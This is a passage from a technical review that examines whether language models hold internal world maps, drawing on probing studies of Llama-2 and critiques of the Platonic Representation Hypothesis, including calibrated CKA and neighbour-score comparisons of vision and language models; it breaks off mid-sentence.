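Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce this map from a model that has none. The model's vectors might record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then give each direction a weight matching its country's latitude, about 62 degrees north for Norway and about 27 for Egypt. Every place would land in the middle of its country. The result would look like a world map, but all the geography would be in the probe's weights, which came from the researchers'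 coordinates.

This shortcut would be enough to produce the published scores. Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's position as the average position of the places in its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than that of any Llama-2 model.

To test for the shortcut, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used it to locate places in that country. The error is the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the target than the target's own prediction did, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. If the model had only unrelated country labels, the probe shouldn't manage even that, because it would have no weight for the missing label. But it might if the model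 had labels for larger regions, since a "Scandinavia" direction would be enough to put an unseen Norway near Sweden. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this possibility and call their result weak evidence. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance.

When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probes, the probes did worse on those continents than a fixed guess at the average position of all the places. I don't think this settles much, because a linear probe fitted on four continents has to extrapolate a long way to reach the fifth. It would fail even on a good map if the model's layout of the globe were curved.

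Barenholtz's comparison with simpler methods is more informative. Static word vectors such as fastText's gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same world places. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2 on the places that had such an entry. The entry vectors have an advantage because each already belongs to the right place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to from the name alone. Even so, their typical error was about 2,450 km, more than three times Llama-2's. Barenholtz also found that the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places were closer to American universities. A probe can use such clues even if the text never states where anything is. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues,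 2026) derives mathematically how readable coordinates can arise from co-occurrence alone.

Country membership doesn't explain all of the spatial information, though. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. This eliminated the world map ($R^2$ of 0.01 or less), but a new probe fitted to what remained could still order places within their countries. Its correlation with true position inside the country was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23, probably because placing a town in the right country reduces the total error much more than placing it correctly within that country.

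Gurnee and Tegmark's American results also count against the country explanation, because all of those places are in one country and the largest model still reached 0.864. Information about the state would account for some of this, but how much is unknown because Barenholtz didn't rerun that dataset. Llama-2 seems to encode countries and regions better than positions within them.

### Whether the models use the map

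A model could contain a map that has no effect on what it writes. For example, a probe might recover Oslo's latitude from the model's vector for the city only because the vector records that Oslo is cold and Norwegian, while later layers respond to those two facts and never to the latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the probe results alone can't rule this out.

They therefore looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several that tracked location across different kinds of places, and they switched off two of them in the smallest Llama-2 model as it processed Wikipedia articles. The predictions that worsened most were mainly about climate with one neuron off, such as the code for a tropical savanna, and mainly about Europe with the other off. In the second case, the probability of "Europe" fell about sevenfold after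 a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in a region.

I think Gurnee and Tegmark go too far in calling the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. They list the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, which shows what the neuron contributes to but not how much it matters overall. Several of the climate passages contain the word "tropical", so the neuron may respond to tropical vocabulary rather than latitude. Their only experiment that steered an answer used a time neuron. Holding it at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book.

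Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the representation of location in two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. In the main experiment, GPT-Neo had to name the country of a city. Halfway through the network, the researchers changed the city's vector in small steps, each of which moved the probe's predicted location closer to the city's true coordinates. They then ran the remaining layers on the changed vector. In a second version, they moved the predicted location away from the true coordinates.

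Moving the reading closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.0018, about one extra correct answer in 550, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 0.5, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible accuracy, so better coordinates could help only a little.

The collapse may have happened because eighty steps away from the right answer left a vector unlike anything the later layers normally receive. A network can fail on such an input whatever the changes meant. Changing the vector by the same amount in random directions would be a control for this. Chen and colleagues report that random noise made no difference in a related experiment, where a separate classifier read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, but they don't report a random-direction control for the model's own answers.

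The classifier experiment also gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as one would expect if the coordinates mattered. But the shift was too small to change the answer from Japan.

Even a larger shift would not have answered the objection about countries. If the probe's latitude direction is really a weighted sum of country labels, moving a city along it changes those labels, so the model's answer about the country should change too. A better test would be to move a city within one country, for instance by giving Seattle the coordinates of Miami, and check whether the model's answers about its weather and neighbouring towns changed to match.

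More recent work on probes in general gives further reason for caution. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often find directions with little causal effect, because a network's output is sensitive to only a small set of directions, which vary with the context. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved their steering of the models tested by a median of 17% to 118% and reduced their accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%. Two probes can therefore detect a property almost equally well but differ greatly in how much their directions affect the output.

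### Direction words on a grid

Researchers build the probe themselves, so its success leaves open how much the model contributed. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, avoided this problem by having the models do the mapping themselves. They wrote out small grids of zeros with a single 1 and labelled each grid with the position of the 1, such as "left" or "northeast". After about 20 labelled grids, the model had to label a new one. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, all text-only OpenAI models, without retraining any of them.

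A model might do well at this just because its training text included similar grids with the usual labels. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the labels, so that "north" might consistently mean right and "east" might mean down. Rotation preserves all the relations between the words but makes any memorised pairing of a word with a position useless. A person told that "north" now means right would work out that "south" means left. In a third version, Patel and Pavlick scrambled the labels at random, which destroys the relations as well.

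In the harder test, the examples covered only some of the words. The model might see north, east and northeast and then have to label a grid whose answer was southwest. There was also a colour version, in which the model had to name colours from their red, green and blue values and the researchers rotated the whole colour space. GPT-3's first answers were correct this often:

| Words to supply | Usual labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels | Guessing among the words |
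|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colour names | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference, while scrambling removed most of the success, as we would expect if GPT-3 was relying on the relations between the words. The smaller models scored close to chance on the direction words, even with the usual labels. The colour scoring was somewhat generous, because it counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

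GPT-3 was still wrong about 70% of the time, although its three most likely answers included the right compass direction in 60% of cases. The compass task also involves very little structure. Text often states outright that south is the opposite of north, and a few such facts would be enough for the task. However, the experiment does show that the relations affected the model's answers, which a probe alone cannot show.

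### Accuracy and causal evidence in newer work

The studies by Gurnee and Tegmark and by Patel and Pavlick remain the standard references on the link between language models' internal representations and the real world. In its review of work on geographical knowledge in language models, *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) cites only these two studies for that link.

Newer studies have extended these results without making them much more precise. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looks for latitude and longitude in models built to turn text into vectors, and finds only approximate positions. It also treats longitude as a circle. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe treated it as a straight line, which puts Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends even though they are neighbours across the 180th meridian.

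*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained language models on local descriptions of places, then used a linear probe to read the places' coordinates from the models' vectors. The same kind of probe did badly at predicting the distance between two places, with an $R^2$ of 0.20. Distance isn't a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear probe would struggle to predict it even from a perfect map.

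Extra training can improve a model's internal map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that coordinates became easier to read from models after training that tied descriptions to locations. In one of them, OpenAI's text-only GPT-OSS, supplying location as a latent representation organised the vectors for Los Angeles into coherent areas, but writing the exact latitude and longitude next to each description did not. Having coordinates in the text may therefore do little for a model's map. However, a map that appears after this kind of training isn't evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

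In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) ran a newer causal test on simple relations between objects instead of places. They gave a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 short sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for directions in its vectors that stood for above, below, left, right, in front and behind. If the model represents space consistently, opposite relations should have opposite directions, and "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "right".

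After the researchers reduced the vectors to a few main dimensions, opposite directions had almost exactly opposite vectors, and combined directions almost exactly matched the sums of their parts. Both patterns were much weaker in the full vectors. "Left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of exact opposites in the later layers, but "in front" and "behind" were about 84 degrees off, which means they were almost unrelated. The combined directions missed their predicted sums by about 67 degrees on average. The model does contain a three-dimensional space, but that space is only part of how it represents these words.

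Tehenan and colleagues then added one of the directions to the model's vectors as it ran and checked whether the relation in its output changed to match. They conclude that the model uses these directions in its predictions. However, they counted a success whenever the right word appeared in the output, and adding a "left" direction could make the word "left" more likely without changing any internal layout of the objects. A stronger test would shift the cup and then ask about a third object whose position depends on it.

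## The claim that vision and language models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about how models resemble each other, including models trained on entirely different kinds of data. Comparisons with CIELAB or a map instead relate a text-only model to something outside it. Huh and colleagues published the hypothesis in a 2024 position paper that combines an argument with a survey of earlier results and some new experiments.

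### What the hypothesis says

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects outside cast on a wall. Here the prisoners are the models, and the shadows are pictures and sentences. According to the hypothesis, networks with different training data, training goals and modalities (types of data, such as text or images) are converging on one statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues define this model as a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur, separately and together.

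The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Vision and language models already represent things in partly similar ways.
- They become more similar as they become more capable.
- What they are approaching is a model of reality.

Researchers can test the first two by comparing models with each other. The third is harder to test, because capable models might converge on something that reflects the habits of photographers and writers more than the world. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks are alike, as Tolstoy's happy families are. The Platonic hypothesis adds that what the networks share reflects reality. The support for this addition is a small case study of colour and a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which observations lose no information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring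 a single underlying reality from convergence, and proposes the more modest reading that models share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

Huh and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis is true, a language model would gain some grounding in the visual world without seeing any images, and that the main benefit of training on pictures and text together might be that the model needs fewer examples.

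### The Wikipedia experiment

The main experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models, 11 by Quanta Magazine's count, came from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families. The vision models were trained in five ways. Some learned to assign labels to pictures, and some to fill in hidden parts of them. Others were trained with DINOv2, a method from Meta that needs neither labels nor captions. The rest were CLIP models, with and without further training on labelled pictures.

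For each picture, the researchers took a summary vector from each layer of the vision model. For each caption, they averaged the word vectors at each layer of the language model. They then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score for every pair of vision and language layers, using ten neighbours per item, and kept the highest score.

Taking the best-matching pair of layers is reasonable, since nobody knows in advance which layers should match. But as Gröger and colleagues point out, it favours models with many layers, because more pairs give more chances of a high score by luck. Larger models tend to have more layers, so this could create part of an apparent trend with model size.

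Huh and colleagues found no strong match when they used only the vector at the end of the caption. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. The trend became clearer when they restricted CKA to near neighbours and shrank the neighbourhood. Their evidence for convergence was therefore mainly about close neighbours from the start, although the hypothesis is about the whole representation.

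They measured each language model's capability by how well it predicted four million tokens of web text, in bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so a lower number means better prediction.

The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. More capable vision models also matched language models better, and CLIP models, which had learned from captions, matched them best. The trend is based on fewer than 11 independent models, because OpenLLaMA is a reproduction of LLaMA. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend levels off for recent models, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that it continues when the captions are informative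 enough.

### How to read a score of 0.16

The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

A score of 1 is an unrealistic standard, because even models of the same modality score far below it. On the Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues got at most 0.538 for two vision models and about 0.5 for two language models. DINOv3, a newer vision model trained without labels or captions, scored 0.143 with the language model Qwen3-8B, a little over a quarter of those same-modality scores.

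Short captions account for some of the gap. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, whereas a picture shows its color. To test the effect of such omissions, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten long descriptions of another set of images to various lengths. The average score across the models rose with caption length.

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, took this further with video. They tested 121 vision and language models, mainly on ten-second clips that ten different people had each described in a sentence. With one frame and one caption, image models stayed below 0.22. With many frames and all ten captions, some scores came close to 0.4, although the researchers hadn't retrained any of the models. They summarised the gains with a formula:

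$$\text{score}=S_\infty-\left(C_f\,n_f^{-\alpha}+C_c\,n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of frames and $n_c$ the number of captions. The terms in brackets are the penalty for having too few of each, and they shrink towards zero as the numbers grow. $S_\infty$ is the score with unlimited frames and captions. Its fitted value was about 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without any text, and 0.37 for DINOv2. These limits are extrapolations from at most ten captions per clip. If they are right, having too few frames and captions explains much of the low score, but adding more wouldn't raise these models' scores far above 0.4.

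A high score can hide a difference in meaning. Zhu and colleagues also used an existing set of simple synthetic clips in which coloured shapes appear one after another. Many video and language models agreed almost perfectly on the three nearest neighbours of each clip and its caption, but much less on which of the three was closest. For a caption like "A red circle appears after a blue circle", the language models' nearest neighbour was "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which uses the same words but describes the opposite order. The caption with the same meaning, "A blue circle appears before a red circle", was farther away.

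### Evidence from other studies

Other groups had found similarities between vision and language models before Huh and colleagues published. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared four families of text-only models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, with three types of vision model. They found that the language models partially converge towards the structure of the vision models. How well a concept matched depended on how common its word was, how many meanings the word had and how widely its representations varied.

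Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, used CKA to compare vision and language encoders on 5,000 captioned photographs. DINOv2 and a version of RoBERTa scored 0.72. Shuffling a fifth of the pairs lowered the score to 0.46, and shuffling all of them lowered it to 0.01, so the match depended on which caption went with which photograph. The high score is compatible with the weak CKA trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because two models can be similar without becoming more similar as they improve.

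The similarity was also strong enough to help match photographs with their captions. Maniparambil and colleagues used 320 correct pairs as a reference, then matched 500 other photographs with their shuffled captions by finding the pairing that made the two similarity structures agree best. With DINOv2, they got 66% right, compared with 0.2% for random pairing. However, their language model had extra training on pairs of related sentences, and they left out GPT-style models because getting a single vector for a whole sentence is harder with those models.

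Their results also suggest that human labels contribute to the match. Among models trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, every model that used the labels matched the language model better than any model that didn't. Labels aren't necessary, though, since DINOv2 learned without them from 142 million images and did about as well as CLIP models, one of which trained on 400 million captioned images.

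Newer studies use different tests. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the pictures people prefer for a caption also align better with the language model's representation of that caption. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds significant neighbour agreement in all 143 video–text model pairs it tested, after correcting for chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports agreement in how representations affect the models' outputs. These studies make it very likely that some similarity exists, but most of them are weaker evidence that it grows with capability.

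### Alignment and performance

If models are converging on an accurate picture of reality, models closer to that picture should do better on other tasks. Huh and colleagues therefore checked whether language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 also scored higher on two tests. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose steadily with alignment, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

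These correlations don't show that alignment improves performance. Models with more parameters and training data tend to do better at almost everything, so alignment and test scores could rise together without either affecting the other. The maths result also looks fragile, because Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and GSM8K scores across 21 language models.

In a separate experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other. They tested the models on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured neighbour agreement within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks were much more alike than models that solved few.

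All 78 models were vision models, so this result isn't evidence about language models. The groups also differed in ways other than competence. Sixty-one were ResNets, an older design, and many of those had trained on synthetic images. The other 17 were vision transformers. If the transformers solved most of the tasks, they may have resembled each other partly because they shared a design or had all seen real photographs.

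### Three proposed pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge. The first is that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but brightness isn't enough for one that must also name objects and judge distances. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once, because different sentences require different knowledge.

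The second reason is capacity. If there is one best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks end up with different approximations. But a large network can also fit the same data in many complicated ways. The third reason is meant to address this problem. Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues propose that this bias grows stronger as networks get bigger.

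The paper's experiments can't separate these explanations, since all three predict that larger and more capable models will be more alike. The test of 78 vision models seems to favour the first, but it measured how many tasks the models could solve after training, not how many they had trained on.

Later experiments have changed one factor at a time. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when the networks being compared had no tasks in common. The single-task networks were also accurate, so better performance doesn't explain the difference. This is fairly direct evidence for the first pressure, though the setting was controlled and far simpler than web text.

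*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compared vision models trained only on images with Meta's Llama 3.1. Increasing a vision model's capacity from one billion to seven billion parameters improved the match slightly. More varied images and more training examples also improved it, and the paper emphasizes the number of examples. Size may therefore matter less than the original trend suggests. None of these experiments isolates the preference for simple solutions, which would require varying that preference while keeping the network's size and training data fixed.

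Some of the convergence may also come from shared training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) kept the task, the design and the amount of data constant and varied how much of the training data two models shared. Models that shared more data were more similar. This could explain some of the similarity between language models that train on much of the same web text, but it applies less easily to a text-only model and an image-only model.

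### Limits of the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that special-purpose systems may not converge. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may need little in common, and either may work better with a shortcut detached from reality than with a general model of the world. Huh and colleagues expect this to matter more if energy and computing power become scarce. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that such constraints could instead encourage convergence by removing unnecessary activity, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

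Models could also be alike because researchers make similar choices when building them. Many developers want systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. The choice of evidence is a related problem. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because shared features explain more. Focusing on cases of convergence is a sensible way to look for a general principle, but a poor way to test one when the layers, the score and the test data can all affect the result.

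The most serious limit is that text and images contain different information. A description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two models' inputs share and each model's capacity limit how closely the models align. This is more plausible but harder to refute, because a low alignment score could always mean that the captions left too much out. To test it, researchers would need to estimate how much information the pictures and captions share without using the alignment score.

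## Whether the convergence survives stricter measurement

Huh and colleagues argued for convergence mainly on the grounds that language models that predict text better also match vision models more closely. But better language models tend to be larger, with longer vectors and more layers, and some similarity scores rise with size even when two models have nothing in common. In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with controls for size, and one used up to 15 million pictures instead of about a thousand.

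### How size inflates the scores

Maria Brbić's laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL ran the first of these studies. She started by asking about two random models that have never seen any data: "why should a metric report non-zero similarity?" (EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026).

CKA often gives a high score in this situation because two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. A random model's table of inner products therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and comparatively small ones everywhere else. A second random model produces a table with the same pattern. CKA compares these tables, so the score can be high even though neither model has learned anything.

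Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level. If one shuffles the items of one model at random, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $P_A$ is model A's participation ratio, roughly the number of directions across which its vectors spread. With 1,024 items, two models that each spread over 50 directions score about 0.05 by chance, and two that each spread over 500 score about 0.49. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of items.

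Untrained language models can even score as more similar to each other than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. Chance may also have inflated the scores. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with the length of the vectors, while a version corrected for chance stayed at zero. Those networks were much simpler than language models, so a shared architecture may still play a part.

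Usama and Chang didn't include vision models, and their result doesn't discredit every high CKA score. The high score that Maniparambil and colleagues found for DINOv2 and a text model fell almost to zero when they shuffled the captions, so very little of it was due to chance. But a raw CKA of 0.6 or 0.8 means little without that check.

The second distortion comes from searching for the best-matching pair of layers, which favors models with many layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 40 offer 960 pairs to choose from. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the best scores were higher for pairs of unrelated models with 128 layers each than for pairs with two layers each. The two distortions compound because models with more layers usually have longer vectors too.

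### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by finding out how high the same procedure scores when the captions no longer belong to the pictures. They call this null calibration, and it works as follows:

1. Score every vision layer against every language layer on the correctly paired items, and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Reassign the captions to the pictures at random, using the same reassignment in every layer. Score all the layer pairs again and keep the highest score.
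3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Sort all these scores, including $T$, from lowest to highest. The score 95% of the way up the list is the threshold, $c$.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling changes only the pairing and leaves each model's vectors and layers unchanged, so whatever inflates the real score also inflates the shuffled scores. Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layers, because Gröger and colleagues found that correcting every layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still favoured models with more layers.

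Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.40 with a vision model, and its threshold is 0.25. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. A larger language model has a raw CKA of 0.50 with the same vision model, but its threshold is 0.40, so its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17. The larger model looks closer to the vision model than the small one does on raw scores, but farther from it on calibrated scores.

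### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
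| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the trend in every measure that uses the whole arrangement and left the neighbour score's trend almost unchanged. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the weaker trend doesn't mean that the whole arrangements are unrelated. Calibration removed most of the evidence that CKA similarity grows with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of growth.

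Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It states that networks trained on different data and modalities are converging on which items are neighbours. Two models that arrange all items the same way must also give each item the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but the reverse isn't true. Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. EPFL's news article goes further and suggests that AI systems do not converge towards a single universal representation, but weak evidence for convergence isn't evidence against it.

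Gröger and colleagues found that the models disagree about how far away the neighbours are. They measured this with a version of CKA in which similarity falls off so steeply with distance that only very close items count. Raw scores were near 1, but almost nothing remained after calibration. This is weak evidence of disagreement about distances, because with such a steep fall-off nearly every pair of items counts as unrelated in both models, which leaves little to compare. With a gentler fall-off, the models agreed more than chance would predict.

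### Ten neighbours in a larger gallery

Agreement between a vision model and a language model in a small gallery may not last in a larger one, because a nearest neighbour is only the closest item available. Koepke and colleagues explain this with the example of a photograph of a car. A gallery of 1,024 pictures may have only a few other vehicles, so the two models will probably pick the same ones. With millions of pictures, both models can find good matches, but these may be different pictures. The vision model can find another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model can find a caption that mentions the same make and model.

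Koepke and colleagues tested whether the convergence survives in a larger gallery. They kept the original 1,024 picture–caption pairs as queries and added items to the gallery, first from Wikipedia and then from a large collection of captioned web images. The vision model was DINOv2 and the language model was OpenLLaMA. Between the original gallery and one of 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Most of the nearest-neighbour matches that remained in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

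A larger gallery doesn't have to lower the score this much. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept a one-neighbour score between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement is easier for these pairs because each shares a design and a training method. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't, agreed less, but their score also held up much better than the vision–language pair's.

Poor captions don't explain the drop either. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe a million of the pictures in about 480 words each. Scores were higher with these descriptions, but they still fell as the gallery grew.

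The score of 0.008 is far above the chance level, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million items. Relative to chance, agreement is much stronger in the large gallery than in the small one, where the score of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that representations can score above chance without converging. Two identical representations would agree on every neighbour, however large the gallery.

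### Is ten among 1,024 fine or coarse?

When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the gallery, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1%, but in a gallery of 15 million the same share is 150,000 pictures, too many to count as a close neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement reported by Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories.

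Gröger and colleagues had varied the number of neighbours from 10 to 100 and found that the trend with capability was clearest at 10. They took this to mean that models improve most at the finest level. But 10 was the smallest number they tested, and the size of the gallery limits how fine the comparison can be, even with a single neighbour. In the small gallery, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour in OpenLLaMA was 0.50, compared with 0.76 among a million items. Many captions in the small gallery had nearest neighbours that were only loosely similar to them.

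An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are roughly the closest 1% of the sample, but they can still differ from it in ways that people see. Among a million items, the trend for more capable language models to match DINOv2 better was no longer clear when the researchers counted ten neighbours, but it returned when they counted the nearest 1%.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues measured how quickly agreement between models falls as the gallery of pictures grows, using photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures. The median ten-neighbour score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. That is a loss of about a third per doubling, whereas unrelated models would lose half. Pairs of vision models lost about 14% per doubling, and copies of one language model trained from different random starting points lost less than 1%.

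Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a denser gallery. This supports the coarse reading more than it challenges it. Scores of 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million can both be right, because they measure agreement at different levels of detail.

### Several captions for one picture

Part of the drop might still come from a flaw in the neighbour score. A picture can have many good descriptions, and a description can fit many pictures, but the score assumes that each picture has exactly one caption.

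Koepke and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 12 generated pictures per text prompt. As they added pictures, more of each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model were pictures made from the same prompt. The language model had only one copy of each prompt, so its nearest neighbours had to be other prompts. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions for each picture had a similar effect. But CKA and RSA, calculated from the same vectors, hardly changed. The models hadn't become less alike, and Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that the fall reflects a limitation of the score.

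The same problem probably affects the 15-million-item gallery. Koepke and colleagues removed repeated captions and nearly identical pictures, but a collection that large must contain many different pictures that fit almost the same description. Comparing two vision models doesn't control for this, because both receive the same pictures. The long Gemini captions are a better control, since a 480-word description fits far fewer pictures than a short caption. The score fell with those captions too, so the many-to-many problem is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

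### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that newer, stronger language models will match vision models better than older ones do. To test this, Koepke and colleagues took 19 older language models from Huh and colleagues' work and fitted a straight line relating each model's benchmark score to its similarity to the vision model DINOv2. They then checked how well the line predicted the similarity of 36 newer language models to DINOv2.

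The answer depended on the benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, $R^2$ for the newer models was between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative value means the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average similarity. On these tests, stronger models were no longer clearly closer to DINOv2. The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag and on a test of text prediction, the original measure of capability, with $R^2$ values of 0.30 and 0.49. But when Koepke and colleagues looked only at recent models without extra training to follow instructions or reason, $R^2$ was slightly negative on those two tests as well.

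The flattening could be due to the captions as much as the models. This check followed the original set-up, with its short Wikipedia captions, and a better language model can't recover details that a caption leaves out. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions raised the match considerably. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend continues when captions are informative enough, which fits this explanation. Koepke and colleagues also compared the language models only with versions of DINOv2, so they didn't test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

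### Structure and distance

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raised a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole arrangement of items and depends on how similar they are. Because the two scores differ in both scale and their use of distance, comparing them can't show which of these explains their different results.

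To separate them, the researchers used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links (here 1,023) that joins all 1,024 items into one network. They scored each pair of models by the share of links their trees had in common, ignoring the links' lengths. After calibration, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with capability. The researchers concluded that shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the whole arrangement.

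Shi and colleagues found that the tree captures much less global structure than it appears to. Because it is the shortest network, it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. A tree score therefore largely repeats the one-neighbour score. In nearly all pairs, the two models also shared more of the remaining links, which join separate clusters, than chance would predict. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size.

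The September study is more convincing about distance. The researchers gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree about its length:

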